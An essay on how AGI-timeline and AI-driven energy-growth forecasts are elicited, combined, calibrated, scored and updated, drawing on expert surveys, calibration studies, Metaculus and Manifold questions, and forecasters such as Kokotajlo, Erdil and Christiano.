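The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders has a much narrower spread than the AI Futures ranges. Its 59 respondents each gave the year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. The median answer was 2033, the middle half ran from 2031 to 2036, and all of them fell between 2027 and 2045. A commenter thought this spread understated the uncertainty, and cited the two superintelligence ranges of well over a century.

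Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that these are different kinds of distribution. The ranges from the AI Futures Project each describe one person's beliefs, while the survey's figures describe how many people's medians differ. If all 59 respondents had given 2033 as the 50% year, the spread of their medians would be zero, although each of them might think that AGI could come next year or next century. He is right, and this mistake is easy to make because both spreads come as a pair of years. (The forecasts also concerned different events, since the survey asked about automating more than 90% of jobs.)

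The survey also asked for a 25% year, which helps show how unsure individual respondents were. The median of the 48 answers was 2030, so a typical respondent had a 25% year 4 years away and a 50% year 7 years away. If such a person's beliefs follow a lognormal curve, their 75% year is about 2038 and their 80% range runs from about 2028 to 2046. The middle half of this person's probability covers 8 years, from 2030 to 2038, while the middle half of the group's medians covers only 5. This is a rough estimate, especially because the survey did not ask for a late year.

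The commenter accepted Shlegeris's point but still thought the survey of safety leaders understated how much people's medians differ. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, by the commenter's reading of a chart, the middle half of respondents' median years for full automation ran from about 2045 to some year after 2120. That range is at least 15 times as wide as the middle half of the safety leaders' answers. The commenter thought this was mostly because the surveys asked different people. Another reader suggested that the definition was responsible, because "more than 90% of roles" is easier to picture than all of them. Both probably contributed, and only a survey that asked both groups the same question could show how much.

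### Who was invited

The respondents were attending an invitation-only summit on existential risk, and the published answers come only from those who agreed to share them. One critic argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of views, which he thought represented about 30% of the thinking in the field. Before the poll, the organisers also gave the guests memos by prominent people who hold those views.

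One of the organisers agreed that the guests leaned that way, as one would expect at such an event, but thought the memos had less influence. Attendees' votes soon decided which memos got the most attention, and many people probably answered before reading any. That dispute was mainly about the survey's questions on priorities. Another commenter had the same worry about the dates, because people who think AGI is very far off are less likely to make a career of AI safety, so few of them would have become leaders in the field.

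Selection of this kind makes a group's median earlier and its spread narrower. Suppose 100 experts expect AGI around 2033 and another 100 expect it around 2060. If 40 from the first group and 5 from the second go into AI safety, a survey of those 45 people will show 89% expecting AGI around 2033, even though the field as a whole is evenly split.

The organisers acknowledged that their sample probably leaned towards people who already took the risks seriously. A reader can't correct for this by shifting the median a few years later, because nobody knows how far the people who stayed away would have moved it. A larger sample drawn in the same way would have the same bias. The 2033 median is a useful summary of what people at this event thought, but it is weak evidence of how much informed people disagree.

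### Splitting the total spread

Anyone who wants one forecast from a group has to take account of both how unsure each member is and how much the members disagree. Variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, separates these neatly. If a planner gives every forecaster equal weight,

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Suppose one forecaster's mean date is 2040 with a standard deviation of 5 years, and another's is 2060 with a standard deviation of 15. Their variances are 25 and 225, which average 125. Each mean is 10 years from the midpoint of 2050, so disagreement adds 100. Combining the two forecasts with equal weight therefore gives a variance of 225, or a standard deviation of 15 years. A survey that recorded only their central dates would capture only the 100 that comes from disagreement.

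Very distant years and "never" cause the same problems for a variance as for a mean. Taking the logarithm of the wait deals with the distant years but not with "never". If the wait follows a lognormal distribution, the mean of its logarithm equals the logarithm of its median, so the published medians can be used directly in the formula.

The typical safety leader's 25% and 50% waits of 4 and 7 years give a variance of 0.69 on this scale. The middle half of the leaders' medians, at waits of 5 to 10 years, adds about 0.26 for disagreement between them, a little over a quarter of the total of 0.95. Taking 2031 to 2036 as the group's uncertainty about AGI therefore leaves out nearly three quarters of the variance. These figures also don't account for the people who weren't invited.

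If the forecasters disagree widely, it may help to bring them together and find out whether they are using different evidence or forecasting different events. If most of the spread comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty, they already share the same doubts, and another meeting won't do much to resolve them.

### Averaging the years or the probabilities

Ana and Ben disagree so much that the method of combining their forecasts changes the answer. One method averages the years they gave for each probability. The other averages their probabilities for each year, then finds the years in which the combined curve reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

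| | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 |
| Ben | 2045 | 2070 | 2120 |
| Average of the years | 2037 | 2050 | 2078 |
| Average of the probabilities (approximate) | 2029 | 2040 | 2100 |

An analyst can average the years directly, so 2030 and 2070 give 2050, but averaging the probabilities requires a curve for each person. Ben gives almost no chance of arrival before 2030, so the combined curve reaches 10% when Ana's reaches 20%, in 2029. By about 2040 Ana is almost certain the technology has arrived and Ben still gives it only a few percent, so the average is 50%. The combined curve reaches 90% when Ben's reaches 80%, around 2100. The exact years depend on which curves the analyst fits.

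The two ways of averaging differ most for the near future. Ana gives a 90% chance of arrival by 2035, and Ben gives about 1%. Averaging the probabilities gives about 45%, but averaging the years gives less than 10%. A government that used the averaged years could neglect preparations for the early 2030s, even though one of its two advisers thinks they will almost certainly be needed.

Averaging the probabilities makes sense when the forecasters hold rival theories and the planner can't tell which is right. If Ana's theory and Ben's each have a 50% chance of being correct, the laws of probability require the planner to average their probabilities. The combined range then includes their disagreement, as the variance formula does. The method also works when a forecaster puts some probability on "never". If Ben put 15% on it and Ana put 0%, the combined forecast would have 7.5%. Averaging their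 90% years would be impossible, because Ben's probability would never reach 90%.

Averaging the years makes sense if forecasters differ because of random error or temperament rather than theory. Suppose Ana and Ben interpret the same evidence in the same way, but she tends to guess early and he tends to guess late. Averaging their dates would cancel out some of the error, as it does with two imprecise measurements of one length. Averaging their probabilities would preserve both errors as two separate humps in the combined curve.

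Averaging the years also keeps the combined range from growing just because people disagree. Its width is the average of the two individual widths, or 41 years here, while averaging the probabilities gives about 71. The wider range counts some doubt twice if each forecaster has already allowed for being wrong, but if their own ranges are too narrow, as people's ranges usually are, the extra width helps correct for that.

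But the result of averaging years depends on the scale used to measure the wait. If the analyst averages the logarithms of the waits instead, on the grounds that Ana and Ben are equally sure when uncertainty is measured as a ratio, the combined forecast becomes 2032, 2039 and 2055. The 90% year moves 23 years earlier, though neither forecaster has provided new information. Averaging the probabilities doesn't depend on the scale, because the chance of arrival by 2035 is the same whether the analyst measures the wait in years or in logarithms.

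Published surveys combine answers in different ways, which makes their results harder to compare. AI Impacts averaged its respondents' fitted curves, so a minority who expect AGI very soon can make its 10% year much earlier. The survey of safety leaders took the median answer to each question, as Müller and Bostrom did. The median reduces the influence of extreme dates and still works when some respondents answer "never", but like averaging the years, it leaves most of the disagreement out of the final range.

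When forecasters differ by only a few years and give similar reasons, the method of combining their forecasts hardly matters. Ana's and Ben's forecasts are 40 years apart, which is too much for temperament to explain. Unless questioning shows that they had different events in mind, the planner should average their probabilities and publish both forecasts alongside the average.

The planner should also be wary of the combined median of 2040, because neither forecaster thinks the technology is likely to arrive around then. The combined curve rises by only about 9 percentage points between 2035 and 2045, so a small change in the weight given to each forecaster can move the median a long way. The median falls in 2033 if Ana gets 60% of the weight and in 2049 if she gets 40%. The chance of arrival by 2035 changes less, from 54% to 36%, and is more useful to someone deciding whether to prepare.

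## Checking whether the ranges can be trusted

A single date can't show whether a forecaster's 80% ranges are any good. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster misses one time in five, and a badly calibrated one may be lucky. A fair test needs many ranges from the same person, for quantities that somebody can look up. Asking 500 people about one event doesn't solve the problem. If AGI arrived next year, the date would fall outside many of their ranges, but all those misses would come from the same surprise.

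### How often ranges miss

In *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (2013, first published in 1982), Alpert and Raiffa asked people for the 25th and 75th percentiles of quantities such as the number of eggs produced in the United States in 1965. Half of the true values should have fallen between the two, but only about 33% did, according to *Overconfidence in Estimation* (Block and Harper, 1991). Alpert and Raiffa then showed some people how overconfident such answers usually are, and told them: "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles [percentiles]!" That raised the figure to 43%.

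Ranges meant to contain the truth 80% of the time do no better. Tversky and Kahneman asked people for the 10th and 90th percentiles of quantities such as the Dow Jones average on a future date, and Block and Harper calculate that 52% of the ranges contained the truth. A second group saw typical values from the first group's answers and judged the odds that the truth lay beyond them. This group was too cautious, on average giving a 34% chance to outcomes that happened 26% of the time. The second task has the same form as a fixed-year question, so the result supports the suspicion that fixed-year questions make a forecaster's curve too flat.

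Small changes of wording also affect how often ranges contain the truth. Soll and Klayman (2004) compared several ways of asking for an 80% range. The ranges contained the truth 39% of the time when people filled in both ends of a single range, and 57% of the time when they answered a separate question about each end. The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern cite these figures in *The case for overconfidence is overstated* because the two methods should produce the same range if people are reporting what they believe. A commenter on the essay adds that most of these experiments don't reward people for honest ranges.

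Another experiment, reported in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, supports the same conclusion. Teigen and Jørgensen asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure of, then asked how often such ranges would contain the truth. The answer could be as low as 50%, so people seem to know more about their own uncertainty than their ranges reveal. This may be why the four-step format, which lets experts rate their confidence after giving a range, works fairly well. When Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested it on public health and ecology specialists in three studies, the ranges contained the truth about 68% of the time after adjustment to a common confidence level of 80%. In the two studies that compared the formats directly, four steps produced less overconfidence than the usual three, in which the question sets the confidence level in advance, but the margin of error ran from almost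 no benefit to a large one.

In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv found that experts' ranges missed the truth about as often as novices' did. They questioned information technology professionals and students about both the technology industry and the students' university. Each group's ranges were closer to the truth on its own subject, but they were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out.

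How familiar people are with a quantity matters more. Block and Harper asked 100 students for 50% ranges. For things the students had seen for themselves, such as the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel, about half of the ranges contained the truth. For things they hadn't, such as the area of Singapore, only 29% did, or 38% if the students had read a warning about overconfidence. The students gave wider ranges for unfamiliar quantities, but not nearly wide enough. People have even less experience of AGI than American students have of Singapore.

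These studies also complicate the advice to leave the median until last. Block and Harper's students became less overconfident when they had to give a best guess first. In *Does anchoring cause overconfidence only in experts?*, Bruza, Welsh and colleagues (2011) also got wider ranges by asking for a best guess first, from 307 students who answered questions about Australian football and general knowledge. They suggest that this happens because people use round numbers. For example, someone who thinks in decades and has already given 2040 as a best guess has to move to 2030 and 2050 for the ends. An interviewer who suspects that a range is too narrow could therefore ask for the median first in a second round.

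### Widening a range afterwards

An analyst who knows how badly someone's past ranges missed can widen their new ones. *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) did this with forecasts from a study of space debris. One expert had given 90% ranges for the number of tracked objects put into orbit in each of 26 years, and 18 of the true values fell outside them, when only two or three should have. His medians were also too high. The correction changed his 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the following year from 572, 712 and 865 to 2, 335 and 1,490.

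The forecaster from the earlier example gave 3, 12 and 48 years as her 10%, 50% and 90% estimates for the arrival of AGI, and nobody has a record of her past ranges. Suppose that her medians are sound, that she misses equally often on either side, and that a lognormal curve fits. If her 80% ranges contain the true value 68% of the time, as in the four-step studies, the corrected range is about 2 to 71 years. If they contain it only 52% of the time, as in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the corrected range is about 1 to 148 years. Neither percentage comes from forecasts of AGI, so no one can say which correction is right. But a planner who takes them seriously should allow perhaps a 15% to 25% chance, rather than 10%, that AGI arrives before her 10% year.

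Clemen and Lichtendahl mention the statistician Leonard Savage's objection that an expert who suspects someone will widen her ranges may narrow them in advance, and the analyst may then widen them further. A commenter on *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, doubts that any mathematical correction will work consistently and thinks changing how people are questioned is more promising. It seems best to publish both the forecaster's own range and the widened one, and to state the assumption behind the widening.

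### Cooke's method

Cooke's method weights experts by their answers to test questions, for which they give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The organisers calculate each weight in four steps.

1. They count how many true answers fall below her 5th percentile, between the 5th and the median, between the median and the 95th, and above the 95th. With 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should score about 1, 9, 9 and 1.
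2. They measure how far her counts are from that pattern with I = Σ s ln(s/p), where s is the share of answers in each of the four groups and p is the share expected.
3. They calculate how likely a perfectly calibrated expert would be to do at least this badly by chance. For n questions, 2nI roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The resulting probability is her statistical accuracy.
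4. They multiply it by a measure of how narrow her ranges are. Her share of the total is her weight, and organisers often give no weight to anyone whose statistical accuracy is below 5%.

Suppose 20 answers split 2, 8, 8 and 2 across one expert's percentile bins, and 4, 6, 6 and 4 across another's. The first expert has a statistical accuracy of about 62% and the second about 0.6%. The second expert's 90% ranges contained 12 of the 20 answers, which is no worse than most people do. Yet if both experts give equally narrow ranges, the first gets about a hundred times as much weight as the second. If the 5% rule is applied, the second gets no weight.

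*Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, including Cooke, 2025) applied this test to 530 experts from 49 studies. Only 27% reached the 5% threshold. On four of five measures, forecasts that weighted experts by performance were more accurate than a plain average. The exception was a measure that does not detect medians that are consistently too high or too low, and that rewards ranges for being too wide. The comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours weighting. But the paper also cites an earlier test on questions that were not used to set the weights, in which weighting made the combined ranges narrower without making them less accurate.

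Cooke's method assumes that someone who does well on the test questions will also do well on the real one. Evidence from training suggests that this is partly true. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) gave people less than an hour of training before geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and accuracy improved by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that practice with feedback carried over modestly to several similar tasks but not at all to two others. Feedback on the job can help more. American weather forecasters constantly estimated the probability of rain in the next few hours and soon learned whether it had rained. By the late 1960s, their probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by only about three percentage points.

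Forecasters of AGI get no such feedback on the event itself. The organisers could ask about benchmark scores or chip production next year, and use the answers to identify who needs training because they don't understand percentiles or always give ranges that are too narrow. But someone who thinks today's methods will soon lead to AGI and someone who thinks they lack something basic might well agree about next year's benchmarks, in which case their scores wouldn't help decide which of them is right. Many of the questions also depend on the same burst of progress, whereas Cooke's calculation assumes that the answers are independent.

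### Scoring a range

A scoring rule gives each forecast a number once the outcome is known, with lower numbers for better forecasts on the scales used here. The rule for a single percentile is the quantile loss. If a forecaster names the year q for a probability p, and the event happens in the year y, her loss is

p × (y − q) if the event comes after q, and

(1 − p) × (q − y) if it comes before.

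For a 90% year, the penalty is 0.9 for each year the event comes after the forecast year and 0.1 for each year it comes before. The penalty is larger for late events because the forecaster said they were unlikely.

Adding the losses for the 10% and 90% years and multiplying by ten gives the interval score for an 80% range. The score equals the width of the range in years, plus ten times the number of years by which the event falls outside it. Suppose the event happens in 2050. A range of 2030–2075 scores 45, because it is 45 years wide and contains the date. A range of 2032–2045 is only 13 years wide but misses by five years, so it scores 13 + 50, or 63.

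Because of the factor of ten, a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving her honest range. Moving the late end one year later adds one point for width, but it also takes ten points off the penalty for a miss if the event comes after the new end. If she thinks that has a 10% chance of happening, the expected reduction is 0.1 × 10, or one point, which exactly offsets the added width. She should widen the range if she thinks the chance is greater than 10% and narrow it if she thinks the chance is smaller.

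A single score, like a single hit or miss, proves little. If the event had come in 2046, the narrow range would have scored better, 23 to 45. Scores based on dates also become unmanageably large when the event comes very late. An outcome in 2500 would give the wider range a penalty of almost 4,300 points, which would outweigh everything else in the forecaster's record. Measuring the time until the event on a logarithmic scale solves that problem, but an event that never happens still has no date to score.

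Fixed-year questions avoid the difficulty. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event has happened by that year and 0 if it hasn't. The example forecaster's curve gives a 21% chance by January 2032, so she would score 0.04 if AGI hadn't arrived by then and 0.62 if it had. Adding up these scores over every possible year gives the continuous ranked probability score, which covers her whole curve.

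But an analyst drew that curve from only three answers, so the score partly measures the analyst's work. Rongen and colleagues took sets of five percentiles given by experts, removed the second and fourth from each set, and tried to recover them by fitting a curve to the other three. Neither of the two kinds of curve they tried recovered the missing percentiles well.

### When nothing has happened yet

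Every year without the event also changes the forecast, as it did for the 2012–13 survey. In general, if the event hasn't happened by year s, the chance that it happens by a later year t becomes

(F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

where F is the original cumulative curve. On the example forecaster's lognormal curve, 21% of her probability lies before January 2032. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the other 79% has to make up the whole.

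| | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast made in January 2027 | 2030 | 2039 | 2075 |
| Same curve, no AGI by January 2032 | 2033 | 2043 | 2082 |

Her median has moved four years later, although she has heard no bad news. Five years have passed, so AGI is now 11 years away by her median instead of 12, though a journalist might report that she has "pushed back" her forecast. The size of the move depends on the curve the analyst draws through her three points. With straight lines, the new median would be 2047.

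If a forecaster believes a technology has a constant yearly chance of arriving, each year that passes without it moves her median one year later. If she believes the yearly chance falls with time, the median can move by more. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects predictions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. In June 2026, it listed a 27% chance of AGI before 2028, 49% before 2030, 57% before 2031 and 68% before 2035. Linear interpolation between those figures puts the median in early 2030. If 2027 ends without AGI, the median moves to 2033, a shift of more than three years after a wait of a year and a half. The figures imply a yearly chance of nearly 20% until the end of 2027 but only about 7% in the early 2030s. This reading is rough because each figure comes from a separate question, and the people who answered may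 not have used the same definition.

In the Metaculus question on "weakly general AI", forecasters predict when a single system will pass several named tests, including a version of the Turing test and an old video game. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast moved 16 months later, from April 2027 to August 2028, which looks like a loss of confidence in AI progress.

Most of that shift could have happened without any bad news. The original median was 20 months away. With a constant hazard, 11 months without the event would have moved it by 11 months, to March 2028. A lognormal curve with the same spread as the example forecaster's would have moved it to about February. A wider curve could account for the remaining five or six months. If the forecasters' original 80% range had run from about three months to ten years away, waiting alone would have moved the median to August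 2028.

So the two medians can't show whether the forecasters became more pessimistic. Different people may also have answered in 2026, or forecasters may have begun to doubt that anyone would run all the tests. To find out, someone would have to take the full curve from August 2025, remove the 11 months that had passed and compare the result with the full curve from July 2026.

Waiting can also help a planner choose between two forecasters. Ana gave a 90% chance of her technology arriving by January 2035, and Ben gave about 1%. If it hasn't arrived by then, a planner who gave them equal weight should favour Ben by about ten to one, since he gave that outcome about a 99% chance and she gave it 10%. Non-arrival in the early years is usually weak evidence. If one forecaster gives a 21% chance of arrival by 2032 and another gives 1%, five years without arrival favours the second by only 99 to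 79. Arrival within those five years would favour the first by 21 to 1.

### What 2026 has tested so far

Forecasters can also predict the steps on the way to AGI, and some of these predictions can already be checked. AI Futures Project graded the predictions that *AI 2027* made for 2025. On the measurable ones, progress had run at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a step that takes two years in the scenario would take about three.

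This is some evidence against the fastest part of its forecasters' curves, but it doesn't show that their ranges were too narrow. They had chosen a scenario faster than their own medians, so they should have expected events to move somewhat more slowly than the scenario did.

In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggested the opposite error in its own panel, with the median expert substantially underestimating AI progress. Moving all AI forecasts in one direction can't correct them, because people who forecast quick progress were too early about some things and more cautious experts were too late about others.

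The checks also test forecasts of benchmarks and other intermediate steps, not of AGI itself. A panel that underestimates how fast scores will rise may still be right about when AI can do most jobs, if high scores matter less than people expect. Forecasters should therefore say in advance how far each result would move their 10%, 50% and 90% years. Otherwise, anyone can decide afterwards that a wrong benchmark forecast was unimportant.

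### Why bets reveal so little about AGI

Bets make people pay for their mistakes, but they may be a weak check on forecasts of AGI. In an online exchange about forecasts of energy use, Kokotajlo told Vasco Grilo, who often looks for bets against short AI timelines, that money would be worth much less to him after AGI. If AGI makes everyone rich, he will have little use for another £100, and if it kills everyone, the winnings are useless.

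Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and a pound after AGI is worth a fifth as much to her as a pound without it. If she bets £100 on AGI at even odds, which match her forecast, she either gains the equivalent of £20 or loses the full £100, an average loss of £40. She should refuse an even bet unless she thinks the probability of AGI, p, is above 83%, because only then does 0.2 × p exceed 1 − p. Someone who inferred her belief from the odds she would accept would put it at 17%, not 50%.

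People who bet on AGI may win only in a world where money has lost much of its value, a problem that sceptics don't face. Betting odds may therefore understate the chance of AGI even when everyone who bets is honest and well informed.

A real bet can avoid much of this problem if the sceptic pays first, because the forecaster then receives the money before AGI arrives. He gives her £100 now, and she repays £200 in 2030 if AGI hasn't arrived. Ignoring interest, this is fair to someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by then. However, the sceptic has to trust her to repay him years later. She might also accept the bet as a loan just because she needs money now, which would make her seem more confident in AGI than she is.

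## How forecasts of AI-driven resource capture are made

Some forecasters name a year in which the world's energy use will pass a threshold. Others give the chance that a Dyson sphere will exist by some date, or calculate how fast robots could build more robots. Their thresholds differ by a factor of billions, so the first step in comparing them is to put them on one scale.

### Counting in doublings

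The world uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts of power. Reaching a threshold M times as high takes log₂ M doublings, so a thousandfold rise takes almost exactly 10.

| Threshold | Multiple of today's use | Doublings | Time at 2% growth a year | Time if use doubles every year | Time if use doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold rise | 1,000 | 10 | 350 years | 10 years | 10 months |
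| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 10,000 | 13 | 465 years | 13 years | 13 months |
| A millionfold rise | 1 million | 20 | 700 years | 20 years | 20 months |
| 1% of the Sun's output | 200 billion | 37–38 | 1,300 years | 37–38 years | 3 years |
| All of the Sun's output | 20 trillion | 44 | 1,550 years | 44 years | 4 years |

A thousandfold rise could in principle happen on the ground, since it needs only a tenth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A millionfold rise needs a hundred times the power of that sunlight, and releasing that much heat here would make Earth uninhabitable, so most of the industry would have to be in space. A forecaster who doubts that space industry will ever be profitable could therefore expect us to reach the first milestone soon but never reach the others.

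The table assumes that the doubling starts from the whole world economy, but an AI-run industry would probably start much smaller. If it began with a thousandth of the world's energy use, it would need ten doublings to match the rest of the world. Total energy use would hardly change for most of that time, so energy statistics would give little warning.

### Two dates from each forecaster

In November 2023, three forecasters drew probability curves for two events and then argued about them in writing for three hours, in a discussion published as *AI Timelines*. They were Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch. The host, Habryka, asked them when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and when "humanity or its descendants" would use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023. Their medians for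 the remote jobs question were 4, 13 and 40 years away, respectively. A commenter who read the published curves put Kokotajlo's median for the energy question at 2031 and Erdil's at 2177. Habryka had warned that the curves were very rough.

Kokotajlo's two medians are only four years apart, and he later explained what he expected to happen in between. AI would replace workers gradually even once it could do their jobs, because there wouldn't be enough computing power for every job, employers wouldn't dismiss everyone immediately, and physical work would need robots that had to be manufactured first. Then the new industry would have to grow. He imagined 1,000 tons of self-copying machinery that doubles every month, reaching about 4 million tons after one year and 16 billion after two. It would take a while longer to overtake the human economy, and about another year to raise energy use a thousandfold.

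He said he had no idea whether a month was the right doubling time. Machines like bacteria might double in an hour, and machines like grass in weeks. Ordinary robots that dig, refine and manufacture might take almost a year, based on his rough guess that Tesla's factories produce their own weight in cars each year. At that pace the last ten doublings alone would take most of a decade, so his 2031 median depends on production much faster than that of today's factories.

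Kokotajlo also said that he had probably widened the gap. He knew he would be debating Erdil, who doubted that even a million superintelligences could raise energy use so much within a decade, and this pulled him towards a later date. An organiser can avoid this by collecting private answers before participants know who else will take part.

The commenter offered to bet Kokotajlo €10,000 that energy use in 2027 would be less than about 32 times its 2023 level. That is the level it would reach if it grew by the same percentage every year and hit 1,000 times its 2023 level in 2031. But in Kokotajlo's sketch, nearly all of the increase comes in the last year or so, after a tiny industry has been doubling unnoticed. Ordinary energy use in 2027 would therefore be very weak evidence against his 2031 median.

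### Why Erdil's dates are a century apart

Erdil gave a 50% chance that, looking back in 30 years, he would think a model based on computing power had captured most of what mattered. In that case, his forecast for remote jobs would look much like Cotra's. Otherwise, he saw no clear path to the technology and expected a much longer wait. He gave a one-in-three chance that the wait would exceed 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 175.

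On the energy question, Erdil also cited a general distrust of arguments with "wild conclusions". He could imagine a compelling story for a thousandfold rise within 10 or 20 years and an equally compelling one against it, and he did not trust himself to judge between them. Cotra and Kokotajlo gave this much less weight. Kokotajlo thought wildness was a poor guide to whether a conclusion was true, compared with models and debate. Erdil replied that any model has a good chance of being wrong, so he should not believe it fully.

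His two medians are more than a century apart, but that isn't necessarily how long he expected industry to take to grow after AI can do remote work. He could have given the same medians if he expected the thousandfold rise either to follow almost at once or never to happen. His tail figures imply roughly a 77% chance that AI can do the remote jobs by 2177. If he thought there was a 65% chance that the rise would follow almost at once, and a 35% chance that it would never happen, his probability of the rise by 2177 would be 0.65 × 77%, or about 50%. That would make 2177 his median, which is the date the commenter read from his curve.

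Erdil did not break his forecast down in this way, though he did say something similar about economic growth. He gave "significantly less than even but still non-negligible odds" to regulation, caution, poor coordination and similar obstacles limiting the acceleration of growth to less than tenfold. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, later made the general point in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the gap between two median dates can be larger than the median gap between the events. His median was about 2030 or 2031 for AI that fully automates AI research and 2033 for AI that beats people at any job, yet he expected the second to follow the first, probably within a year.

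### How their views changed

Erdil has moved his forecast of when AI will be able to do remote work about two decades earlier. In April 2025 he told Patel he expected AI to do "literally everything" a remote worker can do around 2045. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave the same median of about 20 years, with a 30% chance within 10, and this time explained how he reached these estimates.

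He estimated that people who could work remotely earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and asked when the AI industry's revenue would reach that level. If the chip-maker Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion a year in seven or eight years. But fast-growing industries usually slow down. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, then its growth slowed tenfold when the dotcom boom ended. As a second check, he calculated that in 20 years $10 trillion a year could buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains, which seemed to him a natural point for AI to overtake people in economic importance.

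The essay gives no new date for energy use. Erdil thinks a general economic explosion is quite plausible, but that it can begin only after AI has automated much of the economy. He gave only about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, AI software would improve ten times faster for several months without much more hardware. On this view, the amount of ordinary work AI does would help predict a surge in energy use, as well as how well it writes code.

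In Erdil's median scenario from 2023, a single AI company might earn $30 billion a year by 2033, and AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2028. Both had happened by 2026. This is evidence against the slow early part of his curve for remote work, but it is only weak evidence about robots or power stations.

Cotra had also shortened her timelines by January 2025, because AI agents were learning to do tasks that take a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. Kokotajlo's dates for automated coding and AGI later moved back and then forward. He called his views on the doubling time of self-copying machines "very uncertain and unstable", so his 2031 date for energy was much less settled than his dates for software.

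### Christiano's 15% and 40%

In October 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a 15% chance that an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere would exist by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040. People often quote these figures as his timeline for AGI, but he was answering a question from his interviewer, Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* about when there would be "an AI that is capable of building a Dyson sphere". Christiano found the wording slightly odd, because building one depends on a civilisation's physical infrastructure as well as on how clever its AI is.

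He worked backwards from 2030. He thought AI would have to be doing human jobs about two years before it could build the sphere, which left three or four years for AI to get that far. He saw about a 50% chance that models a few generations beyond GPT-4 would be clever enough. Even if they were, he saw a 50% chance that companies would need much more work before they could use them widely. That left a 25% chance, which he wanted to lower further to account for deliberate slowdowns and the possibility that nobody would build such large models in time.

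Christiano called these numbers "pretty made up". He had come up with them six to nine months earlier, and said that his guesses in the interview would imply about 60% by 2040 rather than 40%. He didn't know which figure he would endorse after more thought. A person's forecast can change this much when they work it out in a different way, so anyone who quotes the 40% should also quote the 60%.

He was equally loose about the size of the sphere. He first said it would give a billion times more energy than all the sunlight that reaches Earth, which would take about 43 doublings of today's energy use. A minute or two later he spoke of growth by "a factor of a billion" from today, which would take 30. If energy use doubled every year, the two thresholds would be 13 years apart. This hardly matters in a casual conversation, but it means nobody could settle a bet on his forecast.

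The question in the Manifold market *When we will have an AI capable of building a Dyson Sphere?* came directly from an interview, and traders soon disagreed about what "capable" meant. One asked whether a good plan would be enough, and the market's creator ruled that the AI would also have to command enough industry to carry it out. Another trader thought that people were arguably capable already and would just take a long time.

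### Crowds and play money

A forecast by 46 people on Metaculus looks more solid. Their combined probability for *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (will_aldred, 2024) was 0.3% in November 2025. Construction only has to have started, which is much easier to achieve than a finished swarm. The forecast is also conditional on AGI, so the low figure doesn't reflect doubts about whether AGI will come.

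A companion question, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity's energy consumption?* (2024), helps to explain the 0.3%. In November 2025 its 28 forecasters had a median of 422,000 terawatt-hours a year, with the middle half of the probability between 243,000 and 967,000. Today's use is around 175,000, so the median is about 2.4 times that. Earlier, when only 19 people had answered, the forecast gave a 0.4% chance of use above 100 million terawatt-hours, about 570 times today's. These forecasters evidently expected industry to grow quickly by historical standards after AGI, but much more slowly than Kokotajlo did.

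A few people can change such a forecast substantially. Between the two dates, the median barely changed, but the 75th percentile fell by about 40%, from 1.65 million to 967,000 terawatt-hours. Nine more forecasters had joined by the second date, which may explain the drop, though earlier forecasters could also have revised their answers.

Even a larger crowd would have trouble estimating a probability as small as 0.3%. If no swarm is under construction, a forecaster who said 0.3% gets a Brier score of 0.000009 and one who said 3% gets 0.0009. Both scores are nearly perfect, so the site gives people almost no reason to think hard about which forecast is right. Checking would take a long record, because even among a hundred independent events, someone who says 3% expects only three to happen and someone who says 0.3% expects none. The Metaculus figure is fair evidence that regular forecasters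 think a swarm so soon after AGI is very unlikely, but it is weak support for a chance below 1%.

Manifold's main market on the subject, *In what year will human civilization build a Dyson Sphere?*, deserves much less weight. It sets the threshold at 1% of the Sun's output and counts spheres built by people, by AI that serves them or by rogue AI.

| Period | 2025–49 | 2050–74 | 2075–99 | 2100–49 | 2150–99 | "Never" |
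|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 4% | 12% | 9% | 8% | 8% | 59% |

"Never" here means only that no sphere exists by 1 January 2200, so someone who expects one in 2250 would have to choose "Never". The market's 41% is therefore the probability of a sphere by 2200, and the market has no forecast for later centuries.

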